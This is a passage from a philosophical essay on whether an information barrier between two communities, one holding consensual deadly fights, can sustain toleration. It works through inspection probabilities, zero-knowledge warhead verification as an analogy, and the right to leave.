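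His simplest model has two groups. Each gains *V* from living in its own way and loses *e* when the other does the same. As with the fights and the slaughterhouses, both groups live as they like, so each ends up with *V* − *e*. Information hiding reduces *e* by an amount we can calculate from the simple model of loss. The table sets *V* at 6 and *e* at 10 and shows the results for two communities of people like Petra, whose objections are mixed, and for two communities of people like Mara.

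| | Each community like Petra | Each community like Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Open view | −4 | −4 |
| Barrier, terms known | −1 | −4 |
| Barrier, fact hidden as well | 1 | −4 |

Information hiding makes a bad bargain good for people like Petra, but it does nothing for Mara. Langlois defines moralisms as harms that information carries, and Mara's complaint doesn't come from any message she receives from Birch. By that definition she isn't suffering from a moralism, so the fact that hiding doesn't help her isn't a flaw in his account.

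Langlois doesn't think hiding is enough, even for the harms he discusses. Groups that hear only from themselves may become more extreme, and people want others to respect their way of life, not just leave it alone. He concludes that genuine toleration requires identities to become more alike. One of his examples is the history of Europe's Jews. From the fifteenth century, Frankfurt confined its Jews to a street a quarter of a mile long and about twelve feet wide, where they followed their own laws. In Austria, Joseph II's Edict of Toleration of 1782 gave Jews civic rights, but it also required them to attend secular schools and speak German instead of Yiddish.

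Becoming more alike could satisfy Mara if it meant that Birch gave up its fights. She would then be satisfied because Birch had changed, not because of the barrier. The stronger side also often decides who lives behind the wall and on what terms, as it did with the Frankfurt ghetto.

### Checking a promise from behind a barrier

Langlois points out that modules with no contact avoid conflict only by giving up cooperation. Designers therefore keep an interface between modules, along with standards for testing whether each one follows the common rules. A settlement would also need an interface and such standards if any of its terms limited what a community could do within its own region.

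Suppose Alder persuades Birch to accept one such limit, that nobody is forced to fight. If the border were open, reporters, traders and escaped fighters would bring news of a breach, but a barrier stops them all. If Alder thinks there is a 10% chance that Birch breaks the rule in a given year, it will still think so at the end of the year. It might be wise to raise its estimate, because Birch knows that nobody is looking.

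Now suppose one inspector is let through, who detects 90% of breaches and never raises a false alarm. In 1,000 such years, Birch breaks the rule in 100, and the inspector catches it in 90 of them. She gives a clean report in the other 910 years, 10 of which contain a breach she missed. A clean report therefore lowers the probability of a breach from 10% to about 1.1%.

She also gives Birch a reason to keep the rule. If Birch would lose 100 units by getting caught, a breach is worth the risk only when Birch gains more than 90 from it, whereas any gain would be enough without inspection.

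These results depend on her independence. If there is a 20% chance that Birch controls her and dictates a clean report, she catches only 72 breaches in 100, and a clean report leaves a 3% chance that Birch broke the rule. Even with an honest inspector, the risk accumulates over time. If each year's risk is independent, a hundred clean annual reports in a row still leave a 67% chance that Birch broke the rule at least once.

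Inspection would not resolve Mara's original objection, because the inspector approves every fight between willing adults. It would protect the fighters with the strongest claims, and Birch has agreed to respect that part of Mara's concern.

No inspector could do this job forever across cosmic distances. One who travelled more than 8.2 billion light years could never send back a report, and even if Birch were nearer, it would eventually be too far away for a reply from Alder to reach it. Ord thinks a civilization would want to set its outposts on a good course before they became isolated. Once Birch was isolated, the limit would last only as long as Birch wanted to keep it.

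### Verifying without seeing

Birch may object that an inspector would bring back what the barrier is meant to keep in. Arms control has a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show that the objects it destroys are real warheads, but it won't let foreign inspectors learn how the warheads are built. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

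The inspector first needs one warhead that she has good reason to think is genuine, perhaps because she picked it at random from a deployed missile. A machine then fires neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors. The number of neutrons that get through at each point would reveal the design, so the host country secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 700 at another, the host loads 700 at the first and 300 at the second. Both detectors then read 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A dummy that let 500 through at each point would give readings of 1,200 and 800.

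The host could cheat by preparing one set of detectors to suit the real warhead and another to suit the dummy. The inspector therefore chooses at random which set to use on which object. With two sets and two objects, a cheating host has a 50% chance of passing one round and about a 3% chance of passing five.

The method wouldn't work unchanged in Birch's arenas, because it compares an object with a known sample, and there is no such sample of willingness. Someone would have to talk to the fighters in private. But Alder could borrow two features of the design. First, the inspector could choose whom to interview after Birch had handed over its list of fighters. If 5% of them were unwilling and would say so, 45 random interviews would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Second, the two communities could agree beforehand that she would report only "yes" or "no", so that no name or description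 crossed the barrier and Ines would be as safe as before.

Jonas might not be. If he reads in the report that nobody fought unwillingly this year, he learns that people fought. He can learn something even from a bare "rule kept" if inspectors visit only the communities that need watching. Suppose the terms are vague and Jonas thinks there is a 50% chance that Birch holds fights. If inspectors visit every community that holds them and one in ten of the others, news of a visit to Birch raises his credence to 91%.

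The settlement could avoid this by sending inspectors everywhere and using the same wording for every community. Suppose the rule about unwilling fighters is the only one Birch could break, and the chance of a breach, if there are fights, is still 10%. A clean report then lowers Jonas's credence slightly, to about 48%. A report of a breach raises it to 100%, because Birch can break that rule only by holding fights. He has a 4.5% chance each year of receiving a report of a breach.

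Officials could spare Jonas the annual bulletin by promising to speak only if something went wrong. But as long as he remembered the promise, their silence would give him the same information as a clean report. The alternative is to send reports only to officials who can act on them and never tell the public. That would protect Jonas, but Mara would have to trust those officials to act on a breach nobody else knew about.

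### Leaving for a place one has never heard of

The Archipelago's central promise is that anyone may leave any island. This is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is anywhere to go, so every child there learns about the other islands.

In *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo accepts that people in the inner shells live worse lives, by most standards of welfare, than people in the outer ones, and that this seems unjust to them. He proposes moving people outwards when they die, if they would endorse the move on reflection. Someone who believes death should be final would simply die. Alternatively, a person could be copied while alive, so that one copy stays and the other leaves.

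Both options fall short of a normal right to leave, because someone else decides what the person would have endorsed and she can't correct the answer. If she would have left at twenty and dies at eighty, the remedy comes sixty years late. The copy that stays behind still hasn't had a choice. When a reader asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth, Nardo thought this a plausible bargain. The copy under that restriction might still mind, even if, as Nardo imagined, everyone had millions of copies in space and the restriction affected only about one in a billion of them.

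Sorting has the same problem. The process Langlois describes requires people to know what the communities are like so they can move to one that suits them, and a complete seal would remove that information. The founders of Alder and Birch could sort themselves because they knew both sets of terms, but their children will not all share their tastes. If 2% of each generation would be happier in the other community, a sealed Alder of a million people would have 20,000 in the wrong place who can't find out.

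What Jonas wants conflicts directly with informing people who might leave. A young person in Alder can't choose Birch without learning that it has arenas, which is the fact Jonas wants to keep from his grandchildren. Telling Birch's children about Alder is much easier. They need to know only that a place without deadly combat exists and would take them, and they can learn this without anyone in Alder hearing about Birch. A one-way barrier that let news of Alder into Birch would preserve the right to leave Birch for Alder and would barely compromise what Jonas wants.

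Hiding Alder from Birch matters more than hiding Birch from Alder, because it affects whether the fighters are willing at all. Fighters who have never heard of a life without the arena haven't chosen to reject it. If the barrier blocks the view in both directions, each generation of fighters will know less about the alternatives than the one before, and their consent will count for less. Mara would then have a stronger case against the fights than she had when the border was open, but fewer ways to press it.

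People who leave also carry information across the barrier. A fighter who moves to Alder knows what the barrier was built to hide, so Alder would have to turn him away, keep him apart from its citizens or forbid him to talk about his past. If messages can't cross, he also loses touch with his family for good, which may be enough to keep many people where they are. Across cosmic distances, leaving eventually becomes impossible. In the example where Birch is 5 billion light years away, anyone who sets out for Alder more than about 20 billion years from now will never arrive.
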